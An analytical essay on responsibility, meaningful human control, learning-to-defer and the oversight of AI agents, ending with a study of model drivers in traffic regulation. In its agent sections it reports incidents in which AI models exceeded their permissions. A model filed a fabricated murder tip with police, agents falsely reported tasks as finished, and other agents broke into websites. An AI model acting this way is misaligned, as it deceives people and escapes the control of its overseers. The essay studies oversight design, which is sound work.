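Nobody should have duties beyond their authority, or authority beyond their ability. Control means actually influencing what happens. It requires both ability and authority, but a person can have both and still do nothing. Those who exert more control should carry more of the responsibility.

Suppose a company makes a recruiter responsible for fair shortlists, but software scores the video interviews and rejects everyone below a pass mark her manager chose. She cannot change the mark or reinstate anyone, so her responsibility exceeds her authority. If the software rejects good applicants because of their accents, she will have to answer for the shortlist.

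The company might respond by giving her a button that reinstates applicants. If she has one afternoon to check 400 rejections and sees no reasons for the scores, she has more authority than ability, like the caseworker with 96 seconds for each benefit decision. With a week and a clear explanation of each score, she would have the ability as well. But if the software still sent the rejection letters on the first morning, she would lose control of most cases before she reached them.

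The two rules limit how much responsibility someone can have but don't require anyone to have any. A company could satisfy both by giving nobody a duty to check the shortlist. The rules therefore help to prevent moral crumple zones but not responsibility gaps. To prevent those gaps, someone with enough authority and ability must also have a duty to do the checking.

A mismatch between authority and ability is sometimes deliberate. A law that lets drivers override the automation at all times gives them that authority even in emergencies that unfold too fast for them to react. There may be good reasons for such a law, but in such an emergency, the fact that a driver was allowed to intervene and didn't is poor evidence that she was at fault.

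### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on. Even someone with real influence over the outcome might not understand what the system can do, or might be unable to respond properly in the circumstances.

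They propose two necessary conditions, based on Fischer and Ravizza's theory that responsible people act from a process that responds to reasons. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. A car that tracks its passenger's reasons would drive faster when she is late, but it wouldn't run a red light, because she and everyone else on the road also have reasons to want her to arrive safely.

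The *tracing* condition requires that people can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. A company cannot meet this condition just by naming someone. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that arbitrarily declaring the safety driver responsible for the 2018 Uber crash would not meet it. The driver would have needed suitable training and a car that made it feasible to act.

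Neither condition requires a person to be constantly at the controls. If an engineer understands how slowly drivers take over and designs the car to brake by itself, people may have more meaningful control over it than if the car gave the driver a four-second warning to take over.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn these conditions into four properties that designers can work towards. The first is an explicit boundary around the situations in which the system should operate, covering what is morally acceptable as well as what is technically possible. Using a hammer as a weapon, for example, is possible but not acceptable. A car's boundary might exclude certain roads or weather, and software can enforce part of it by preventing the car from driving itself there. Moral limits are harder to program because people disagree about them, so people must be able to decide when to depart from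 them.

The second property is that people and machines have compatible models of the task and of each other's limits. If the driver thinks the car is steering but its software has registered her as the driver, nobody is steering. In hiring, an employer may want "creativity" while the software scores candidates by a different definition of it.

The third is that the people involved have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. A machine can have ability and authority too, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only people can have. So when a designer gives a machine the authority to reject applicants, a person has to be responsible for how it uses that authority. That person could be the manager who chose the pass mark or the engineer who tested the scores, as long as they could have found out what the software was doing and changed it.

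To apply this property, a designer needs a realistic estimate of what people can do, which must come from research on human performance, not the job description. The designer must also study how the machine behaves in its real setting, since a machine that scores well on a standard test may perform worse there. Both estimates can go out of date. The relation between the machine's inputs and the right answers may shift, and people change their behaviour in response to automation, for instance by driving faster when a car helps with the steering. A driver who rarely drives without automation may lose the skill she needs to take over, while keeping the same authority.

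A designer who finds a mismatch can increase the person's ability, for example by providing training of the kind the EU's AI Act requires, warning them earlier or giving them fewer cases. If that isn't possible, the designer can reduce the duty, or move the authority to a machine or another person who can use it. Another option is shared control, in which person and machine both work on the task continuously, so neither has to take over a task it wasn't already doing.

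The fourth property is a clear link between the machine's actions and human decisions. People who make morally important decisions about a system should know at the time that they are responsible for them. If the system causes harm, an investigator should be able to trace it to the decisions that led to it, which requires good records. If the recruiter's manager had recorded who chose the pass mark and why, the company could not so easily present the shortlist as her work.

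Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and they don't specify how much of each is enough. Their framework also cannot guarantee good conduct, because people in full control of a machine can use it to do wrong.

### When the reasons do not settle the choice

The tracking condition assumes that the relevant reasons determine what the system should do. Kozlovski objects that they often don't. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, yet they do not seem equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but for many people it would not.

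When an employer chooses between an applicant with more experience and one with more original ideas, the employer's reasons may support hiring either without favoring one. Software that ranks the two must still put one first. An explanation that lists the top applicant's strengths will then be true, but it won't show why she ranked above the other.

Kozlovski considers three proposals for making tracking more precise and finds that none solves this problem. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that systems should track normative reasons, the facts that really count in favour of an action, rather than people's actual motives. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motive to take an umbrella but no good reason to. Kozlovski replies that it is often the good reasons that fail to settle a choice. He also doubts that a car should always ignore bad motives.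 For example, it is not obvious that the car should refuse a gambling addict who asks it to drive him to a casino.

A moral boundary around the system rules out some options but may leave several acceptable ones. The third proposal, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, ranks reasons from immediate intentions to more general aims, so that a general aim such as safety can override a driver's wish to turn the wheel. This ranking resolves some conflicts, but not those between two general aims when neither outranks the other.

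Kozlovski discusses two possible replies but leaves developing them to later research. If the difficulty comes from vague standards, someone can make them more precise, for instance by deciding that "best applicant" means the one who will need the least training. The philosopher Ruth Chang instead holds that such options are "on a par", and that a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing to it.

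Both replies leave something for a person to decide. An employer could choose the more precise standard in advance and record who chose it, which would also provide the link that the fourth property requires. Or the software could report that two applicants are on a par and leave a manager to commit to one. Unresolved reasons therefore need not create a responsibility gap, but they do if the software chooses between the applicants and nobody knows that they were on a par.

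### Learning to defer

Handing difficult cases to a person is also the idea behind a family of algorithms called learning to defer. Fitts compared people and machines in general, whereas these algorithms compare a particular person with a particular machine on each case. The system sends a case to the person when

person's expected loss + cost of asking < machine's expected loss.

The expected loss is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a basic version in which all errors are equally bad and asking the person carries no penalty, so the system defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) adds a penalty, mainly for computation, and weighs it against each expert's accuracy.

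To train a system to defer to a person, developers need examples with both the correct answer and the person's answer. One method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training always rewards the correct answer, and also rewards "defer" on examples the person got right. In use, the system defers when "defer" scores highest. The person may have information that the machine lacks, such as a patient's history, so deferring can be worthwhile even when the machine has extracted everything it can from an image.

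Suppose a hospital has three scans to read. An error on any of them costs 100 units, and a doctor's time costs 3 units per scan.

| Scan | Machine's expected loss | Doctor's expected loss | Doctor's loss plus cost of asking | Saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Blurred image | 20 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Faint shadow | 45 | 30 | 33 | 12 |

The doctor is more accurate on all three scans, but on the clear image her advantage is too small to justify her time. The machine should read that one and send her the other two. The total expected loss is then 2 + 11 + 33, or 46 units, compared with 67 if the machine reads everything and 48 if the doctor does.

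If she has time for only one scan, she should read the one with the faint shadow, because asking her about it saves the most. The total then rises to 55. The rule is to choose the scan with the largest saving, which is not always the hardest one. If her chance of error on the faint shadow were 40%, asking her would save only 2 units, and she should read the blurred image instead.

In a real hospital, scans arrive throughout the day, so the system cannot rank them all in advance. It can achieve a similar result by requiring a larger expected benefit before it sends a scan to the doctor. If that threshold is between 12 and 15 units, the system sends only the scan with the faint shadow.

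### Overloaded and tired operators

Researchers have recently tried to keep the number of deferred cases manageable. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) treats workload control as essential for avoiding mistakes from fatigue and overwork. It describes a method by Nguyen and colleagues that builds workload limits into training, and a simpler one by Ponomarev that limits the proportion of cases a system can defer. However, this second limit does not prevent a rush. If it is set at 10%, a doctor could receive up to five scans in an hour with 50 patients and up to 20 in an hour with 200.

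*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses congestion for language models that can pass questions to busy human experts. The system learns when to defer while it is in use. It gets human feedback only on the questions it defers, and that feedback arrives late. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, 2026) allows the available experts and their reliability to change over time.

A person's reliability can change a great deal within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A system that assigns cases as if a radiologist were equally accurate all day will send her too many when she is tired and too few when she is fresh.

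Mou and colleagues therefore built a system that accounts for the time and the person's recent record. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose performance followed a pattern from a study of fatigue over a working week. They measured the chance that the system would score an image with a given finding above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.792 with ordinary deferral and 0.836 with the new system. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

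Mou and colleagues also tested the system on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using the accuracy patterns of three real people who had labelled such images. For a person whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through, the system raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. When they replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were similar, though one was too small to distinguish from chance.

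Most of the gain came from knowing how the person's accuracy usually varies over time. Without feedback on recent answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 percentage points. This matters for employees because Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of each person's mistakes to monitor them. A hospital might get much of the benefit from a timetable based on past shifts. Feedback becomes more useful when someone departs from their usual pattern, for example after a bad night.

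If the system stops sending cases to a tired doctor, it gets no feedback to show that she has recovered, so it may need to send her an occasional case to check. It may also misjudge her reliability. Mou and colleagues note that a system that takes over more cases when it rates the expert as unreliable can weaken human oversight, and they recommend that experts remain able to override it.

The allocation itself can cause the tiredness. Mou and colleagues describe a model by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which a person's accuracy depends on how much work they have already done, first improving as they settle in and then declining. If a long run of difficult scans raised the doctor's chance of error on the faint shadow from 30% to 43%, it would no longer be worth asking her. This is a version of Dekker and Woods's objection, because the division of work has changed the ability it was based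 on. Mou and colleagues' simulated experts do not capture this, since their accuracy depends on the time and not on how hard the previous cases were.

### Answering for the hardest cases

Even if the doctor stays alert, the most accurate allocation can make her look less accurate than the machine. When she has time for only one scan, she reads the one with the faint shadow, where her chance of error is 30%. The machine reads the other two, where its chance of error averages 11%. A manager who compared their records would conclude that the doctor errs nearly three times as often, although she is more accurate than the machine on each of the three scans.

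Machines tend to be least sure of cases that people also find difficult, so this is likely to happen often. The algorithm minimises total loss without considering who will have to answer for the remaining errors. It can also take away the easy cases that gave the doctor practice and a sense of what a normal scan looks like.

The hospital could protect her record by sending her the blurred image instead, but the expected loss would rise from 55 to 58 units, and patients would bear it. The hospital would do better to keep the accurate allocation and judge her by the substitution test, comparing her only with doctors who read the same kind of deferred scan. She passes if they would also miss three faint shadows in ten.

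The doctor would probably have read the blurred image correctly, but she never saw it, because the hospital had paid for only enough of her time to read one scan. If the machine gets it wrong, whoever set that limit and accepted the extra risk is responsible. The same person could decide to have a second doctor read the faint shadows. At 3 units per reading, this would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of error from 30% to below 27%.

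## People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, and it chooses each step in light of the last. Its operator sees a fraction of the steps, often hours afterwards, whereas the doctor with the three scans sees every case she is responsible for. The operator influences the agent mostly through decisions she makes before it starts, about its goal, its permissions and when it must stop or ask her.

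*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) gives the example of a woman who leads a research group and has an agent handle her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies, books meetings and turns down unimportant requests, dozens of times an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose most of the time she hoped to save.

### A review budget

Suppose the agent takes 40 actions an hour, and the group leader needs three minutes to check one properly, because she has to open the earlier messages and remember who the correspondent is. The share she can check is

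share = minutes spent reviewing per hour / (actions per hour × minutes per check).

Checking everything would take 120 minutes for each hour of the agent's work.

| Arrangement | Share checked by a full-time reviewer | Share checked in six minutes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, three minutes per check | 50% | 5% |
| One agent, 30 seconds per check | 100% | 30% |
| Five agents, three minutes per check | 10% | 1% |

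The second row may not be an improvement, because a glance finds fewer mistakes than a proper check. If a reviewer catches four in five mistakes with a proper check and one in ten with a glance, six minutes of proper checks will catch 4% of all mistakes and six minutes of glances will catch 3%.

Some problems are also visible only when the operator sees several actions together. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent forwards unpublished manuscripts six times. It has a sensible reason each time, but the confidential work circulates far more widely than the group leader would have allowed. If she checks a random 5% of actions, she has a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six messages. Her chance of seeing two or more, which she would probably need to suspect a pattern, is only 3%.

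She can do much better by choosing what to check. In a 40-hour week the agent takes 1,600 actions and she has time to check 80. If software picks out the 50 messages with unpublished files attached, she can read them all and will see all six. That leaves 30 checks for the other 1,550 actions, or about 2%, so she is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to flag.

AI developers have a much larger version of this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a search for test runs in which the company's Claude models had reached the open internet. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years, so only software can do the first reading. The search found four models that had reached it. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation without internet access. The most important mistake was the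 configuration error that had connected them before they took any action.

### How often people approve and interrupt

The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default. The Decoder reports that new users let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% among people who had completed about 750 sessions.

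Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.) They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble, or they may set harder tasks. Users who have switched off approval requests also have to interrupt if they want to object. People who reach 750 sessions are probably more satisfied with the agent than those who gave up early, so the figures don't show that experience changed anyone's behaviour.

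The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. An operator who waits for a turn that long to finish may have many actions to review at once.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which software instead of the user screens the agent's actions, the default for several types of subscription. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change partly with the finding that users approve 97% of requests, which may mean that approval has become a habit. The percentage alone can't show that it has. If three requests in 100 were harmful and users refused only those three, they would also approve 97%. An operator's approval rate, like the factory inspector's, depends on her threshold as well as her ability to tell good from bad.

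Anthropic's stronger evidence is that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, though the company was defending its own product and chose the measures. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests tire people out and that auto mode is the better solution, but he points out that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

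In auto mode, the new default, the agent continues if the operator does nothing, whereas under manual approval it stops. If it deletes a database, the record will no longer show that she clicked "yes". An operator who approved everything out of habit wasn't really checking, so this record is more accurate, and it makes her harder to blame.

None of these figures show how much worse people review when they get more requests. An experiment could measure this by giving one group 20 requests an hour and another 200, planting the same proportion of harmful ones in each, and comparing the share of harmful requests each group stops. Without such results for a particular kind of work, the detection rates in any review budget for it are guesses.

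### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that operators supplement the usual monitoring with *anticipatory oversight*, which takes place before the agent acts. The operator writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule fits, and when it must hand a decision back. For example, a group leader's agenda might forbid the agent to send unpublished work outside the group and require it to ask her before answering a journalist. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

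A human secretary would learn many of these considerations from colleagues, and the group leader could ask him whether he understood why a meeting mattered. She can't rely on an agent to learn them that way, so she has to write them down.

She has to foresee the kinds of harm her role obliges her to guard against, such as leaks of confidential work and neglect of her students, though she doesn't have to predict every message. She also has to be able to explain why each consideration has the weight it does in the agenda, and why she inspected the agent's work as often as she did.

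To make this possible, the software must represent reasons that have exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and put revisions into effect promptly. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. An operator who reads only the agent's summaries could miss such failures. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should wait to deploy a high-risk system that cannot meet these requirements.

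An organisation could still write an agenda and file the inspection reports without changing anything. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and their definition suggests a test for it. An agenda guides an agent only if the agent would behave differently under a different agenda, so the group leader could change an instruction in a trial run and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

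### When every step was permitted

The main example is an agent that handles meeting requests for a group leader. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, when other people have already taken the free slots, so it declines their requests more often. If students send 30 of the week's 60 requests, and the agent declines 18 of these and six of the others, it refuses 60% of students' requests and 20% of everyone else's. The group leader could examine all 24 refusals one at a time, agree with each, and still not notice that the agent was turning students away three times as often as other people.

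Anyone who has supervised students for long probably knows that they make their requests late, so a careful operator might have reserved some hours for them, or told the agent to alert her if it refused more than a third of their requests in a week. An operator who is new to the job has a fair excuse for the first week, but a much weaker one after a month of never opening the records.

Responsibility also depends on where the process failed. Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure, which the table applies to the students' requests.

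| Failure | What happened | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never wrote that students should have priority | The group leader |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software reduced it to a rule about meetings with "supervision" in the title | The provider |
| Compliance | The software represented the instruction correctly, but the agent declined the students anyway | The provider |
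| Inspection | The records showed the pattern and she didn't read them | The group leader, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

### Owing an explanation before deserving blame

On this account, responsibility is first *answerability*, which means owing an explanation to the people affected. The neglected student can demand to know why the agent kept turning him away. The group leader might justify the refusals by showing that her other commitments were more urgent. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda was faulty but arguing that she could not reasonably have known. Blame becomes appropriate only if she has no good answer.

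Baum and colleagues put answerability first because handing work to an agent means giving up control over its individual actions. If responsibility required that control, nobody would be responsible for most of what agents do. They therefore ask whether the agenda and the inspections were adequate for the supervisor's role. They also treat answerability as *strict*, meaning that it applies even when she did everything right. If a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have predicted, she still owes its author an explanation.

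This conflicts with the philosopher David Shoemaker's view that a person can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by co-author Maximilian Kiener, who distinguishes that opportunity from an earlier one to take precautions. The group leader could not have foreseen this leak, but she could take precautions against leaks in general and had a duty to do so.

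The reply is persuasive partly because an explanation isn't much to ask for. It doesn't settle who should pay compensation and may not satisfy someone who wants a person to blame.

Holding one party answerable also doesn't make another less answerable. The group leader and the provider can both owe a full explanation for the same leak, just as the driver and the machine each score 1 in Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility when either could have prevented the crash. An employer may also owe an explanation. If it gives an employee five agents and six minutes an hour to review them, her workload will largely explain why she missed something.

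### Passing authority along a chain

Agents can also delegate parts of a task to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that current methods divide tasks by simple rules and cope badly with changing conditions and unexpected failures. It treats delegation as a sequence of decisions that assigns the task and transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Under this framework, each party needs clear roles and limits, a clear statement of what the other wants, and some basis for trust. The framework applies to both people and AI systems that delegate work, so an agent that delegates to another agent has to meet the same requirements as the person who gave it the task.

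Suppose the group leader lets her agent spend up to £500 on a conference trip before Friday. The agent asks a second agent to book the hotel, with a limit of £200 and a deadline of Wednesday. Authority should narrow at each step, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) builds this into a formal system of permissions for chains of agents. But if the first agent gives four helpers £200 each, together they can spend £800 without any of them exceeding its limit. The system also needs to track the total, for the same reason the group leader needed to count the refusals.

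Instructions can get lost as agents pass them to other agents. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving a supervisor's instruction not to reveal whom she is meeting, and errors are independent, the instruction has only a 77% chance of surviving five handovers. Copying her original instruction to every agent would avoid this.

An AI agent's actions must be traceable to an accountable person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent temporary rights to act. The owner issues a digital credential that names the agent, expires at a set time and can be cancelled early. If an agent booked a hotel for a group, an investigator could then trace the booking to the group leader. But tracing an action to someone doesn't establish that they understood the system or could have done anything about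 it, as with the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash. If a travel company supplied the hotel agent, the company should answer for how it worked, and the group leader for the authority she gave it.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about the case, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive,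 but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic was in the best position to notice, because it had the logs. Expecting a person to catch one form among many automated runs late at night would be unrealistic, but software could have listed every form the model submitted, and someone could have read the list within days. The police also had the tip in their records, but they had no reason to search their spam for the output of a test they didn't know about.

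Checking was also Anthropic's job. The company built the model, chose the task, wrote the instructions and connected the model to real websites. The failure could be one of specification, because the instructions allowed forms, or of compliance, because a false murder tip is arguably "destructive", but Anthropic has to answer for it either way. Baum and colleagues limit their account to individual operators, not institutions, so we cannot use it to identify which employee should explain the failure. The person who wrote the instructions is an obvious candidate, but it would be unfair to ask only that person if someone else had allowed internet access or had failed to assign anyone to read the logs.

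The company could have taken reasonable precautions without foreseeing a page about a murder. An agent that performs tasks on random web pages will certainly encounter forms, and real people read what is submitted through them. The company could have let the model fill in forms but blocked it from sending them, or used offline copies of the pages. Either would have prevented this tip with little harm to the test, which needed only example tasks. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks that clearer targets, permissions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures it disclosed. It adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so instructions can't be the only safeguard. It has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

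Other developers had similar trouble. Bot Mutiny mentions OpenAI agents that broke into websites and a Google model that guessed its way into three companies' sites during a test. The substitution test might excuse an individual engineer, since a peer could easily have made the same mistake. It is a weaker excuse for the company, because a whole industry can neglect a sensible precaution, as the court reasoned in *The T.J. Hooper*.

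Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. For the tip to the police, that was partly because of a spam filter outside Anthropic's control. If the tip had reached a detective, Anthropic would have had much more to answer for, even though its precautions would have been no worse. The last delay, between finding the tip and telling the police, was easier to avoid than the first. It lasted nine or ten days because Anthropic completed its technical review first. The police needed only the tip's date and wording to disregard it, and Anthropic could have sent those the day it found the tip.

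## Testing model drivers against real near-crashes

UN regulators have published figures for how quickly a careful driver would react in some traffic emergencies, but nobody has worked out how quickly a careful company would find one false tip in its logs. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains two model drivers, which are sets of equations for when a competent and careful person would brake and how hard. Anyone can run these benchmark operators on a computer.

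Regulators want model drivers because no car can avoite every collision. If someone swerves into a lane just ahead of a much faster car, neither a person nor a machine may be able to stop in time. An approval authority can run the model driver through a simulation of the same event. If the model driver avoids the crash, the automated car should avoid it too. If the model driver crashes, the authority can treat the crash as unpreventable and expect the car only to make it less severe. The regulation offers the models as guidance for three motorway situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes.

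### The first model

When another car cuts in, the first model driver responds in these steps:

1. It ignores the other car until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, and another 0.75 seconds before it can brake.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds.
4. Its deceleration rises to 7.6 metres per second squared over 0.6 seconds and stays there.

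Suppose the model driver is travelling at 110 kilometres an hour when a car moves in front of it at a steady 74, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second.

| Phase | Duration | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk and starting to brake | 1.15 s | 11.50 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 5.54 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.02 s | 3.92 m |
| Total | 2.77 s | 20.96 m |

The model driver avoids a crash if the gap is more than about 21 metres when it first perceives the cut-in. More than half of that distance goes by before it brakes at all. For other closing speeds *c* above about 2.3 metres per second, the gap it needs is

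1.15*c* + (0.6*c* − 0.46) + (*c* − 2.28)² / 15.2.

The two-second rule does not cause a crash in this example. If the other car is 40 metres ahead when it starts to move across, the model driver waits until the gap is 20 metres and then needs only 9.5 metres to avoid a crash. But at closing speeds above about 26 metres per second (93 kilometres an hour), two seconds are not enough, and the model driver would crash however early it saw the other car.

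### A model that anticipates

A good driver who sees a car drifting towards her lane may ease off long before there is an emergency. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, criticised the regulation's original models for omitting this early response, since those models either did nothing or braked fully. The researchers proposed a model with graded responses, which is now the regulation's second model driver.

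The model driver first checks whether the other car's predicted path could lead to a collision, both sideways and lengthways. It then calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for how far the situation falls short of defensive driving and one for how close it is to an accident. This is fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of safety instead of a sharp line between safe and unsafe. While the accident score is zero, braking increases in proportion to the defensive-driving score, up to a comfortable 4 metres per second squared. Once the accident score is above zero, braking can reach 6 metres per second squared.

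If a driver brakes early at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds, a closing speed of 10 metres per second falls to 6. By the formula above, the gap that the first model needs for an emergency stop falls from 21 metres to 11. Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations that counted as unpreventable, so a model that anticipates sets a higher standard for the machine. The anticipating model also classified real traffic situations better than the three alternatives they tested.

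Their recordings, however, showed everyday traffic on German motorways. A model driver that exists to judge emergencies also needs testing on emergencies.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested model drivers against real near-crashes. It used data from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years.

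In an earlier project, Chau and Liu had extracted 685 events in which another vehicle cut in or merged, only three of which were crashes. They reviewed the first 209 near-crashes with complete data, as many as their resources allowed, and kept 51. They excluded events in slow traffic or on bends, cut-ins that were not really dangerous, and events in which the other vehicle was on camera too briefly. They also excluded events in which the driver steered instead of braking, or in which the driver's distraction contributed to the danger. No full record survives of how many events they excluded for each reason. Olleja and colleagues removed 11 more because the video was too poor or something hid the other vehicle, and two because they could not tell when the driver's response began, which left 38.

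For each event, the researchers marked the other vehicle's position in the video and reconstructed its path, using radar, where available, to correct the distances. They counted the driver's response as starting when the car's deceleration reached 0.2 metres per second squared. They then removed that response, so the simulated car kept a constant speed until the model driver being tested braked. The other vehicle always followed its original path.

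They also ran the events with no response. The car crashed in 24 and got through the other 14 without contact, so only those 24 could show whether a model driver could prevent a crash.

| Compared with the real driver | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |

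When the first model braked, it did so a median of 0.5 seconds later than the real driver. It crashed in three events where the real drivers had avoided a crash. The second model braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real driver and never crashed. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away.

The other vehicle's position when the driver or model responded helps to explain the difference. In 63% of events, the real driver responded while the other vehicle was still entirely in its own lane, at a median of 23 centimetres from the line. When the first model braked, the other vehicle was typically 24 centimetres over the line.

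All three crashes involved vehicles that moved sideways quickly. The first model waits 1.15 seconds before braking, however abrupt the cut-in is. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a 1.8-metre-wide car drifting across at half a metre per second is about 10 centimetres over the line when the model driver brakes. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over. Real drivers seem to respond sooner when the danger is more urgent. Olleja and colleagues suggest building this into both models, for example by including the other vehicle's sideways speed.

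They conclude that the first model seems neither competent nor careful, and that the second may be too careful.

### Who is missing from the sample

These two conclusions are not equally well supported. All 38 real drivers avoided a collision because the sample contains only near-crashes. Even if one driver in ten normally crashed in such cut-ins, the sample would still show none, so comparing the drivers' perfect record with the model's three crashes is biased against the model. The bias is probably small, because only three of the original 685 events were crashes. The model's crash rate is very uncertain, though. Three crashes in 24 is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 32%.

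Leaving out distracted drivers makes sense, since a careful driver would have been watching the road. But leaving out drivers who steered may have removed some of the hardest cases, in which braking alone would not have been enough. The first model can only brake, so it might have done worse if those cases had been included.

Two thirds of the real drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the United States. Olleja and colleagues cite evidence that inexperienced drivers notice hazards more slowly, so a careful and competent driver should at least match the drivers in this group.

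Part of the half-second delay could come from how the researchers measured it. A car can decelerate at 0.2 metres per second squared when the driver just lifts her foot off the accelerator, whereas the first model's response starts with the brake. Moving a foot between pedals takes perhaps a fifth of a second. Accounting for this might narrow the timing gap, but the crashes would still occur.

The case against the second model is weaker. SHRP2's researchers found dangerous events largely by searching for sudden manoeuvres such as hard braking. A driver who saw the other car drifting and eased off two seconds earlier might never have had a near-crash, so the most careful drivers may be missing from the sample. The second model could therefore brake earlier than the drivers in the sample and still behave as a careful driver should. The timing comparison also doesn't account for how hard the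 model braked, and the model's first response can be gentle.

Better evidence of excessive caution comes from ordinary traffic. Mattas and colleagues found many cases in which the second model reacted to vehicles that never crossed the lane line. A driver who slows for every small movement in the next lane annoys passengers and may surprise the driver behind. To find out whether the model is too careful, researchers would have to count these false alarms and weigh them against the crashes it prevents.

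Olleja and colleagues recommend testing model drivers on crashes as well, because crashes show the limits of what people can avoid. SHRP2 contains many crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from it to test safety indicators in October 2026. But only three of the 685 cut-in events were crashes, so researchers would have to look elsewhere for enough cut-in crashes.

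### What a wrong benchmark does to responsibility

Suppose an automated car hits a vehicle that cut in 18 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. The first model driver needs 21 metres to avoid a collision, so by that standard the crash was unpreventable. A driver who responds half a second sooner needs 16 metres and would have avoided it. If the authority uses the first model, the manufacturer has an excuse for a crash that an ordinary attentive driver might have prevented.

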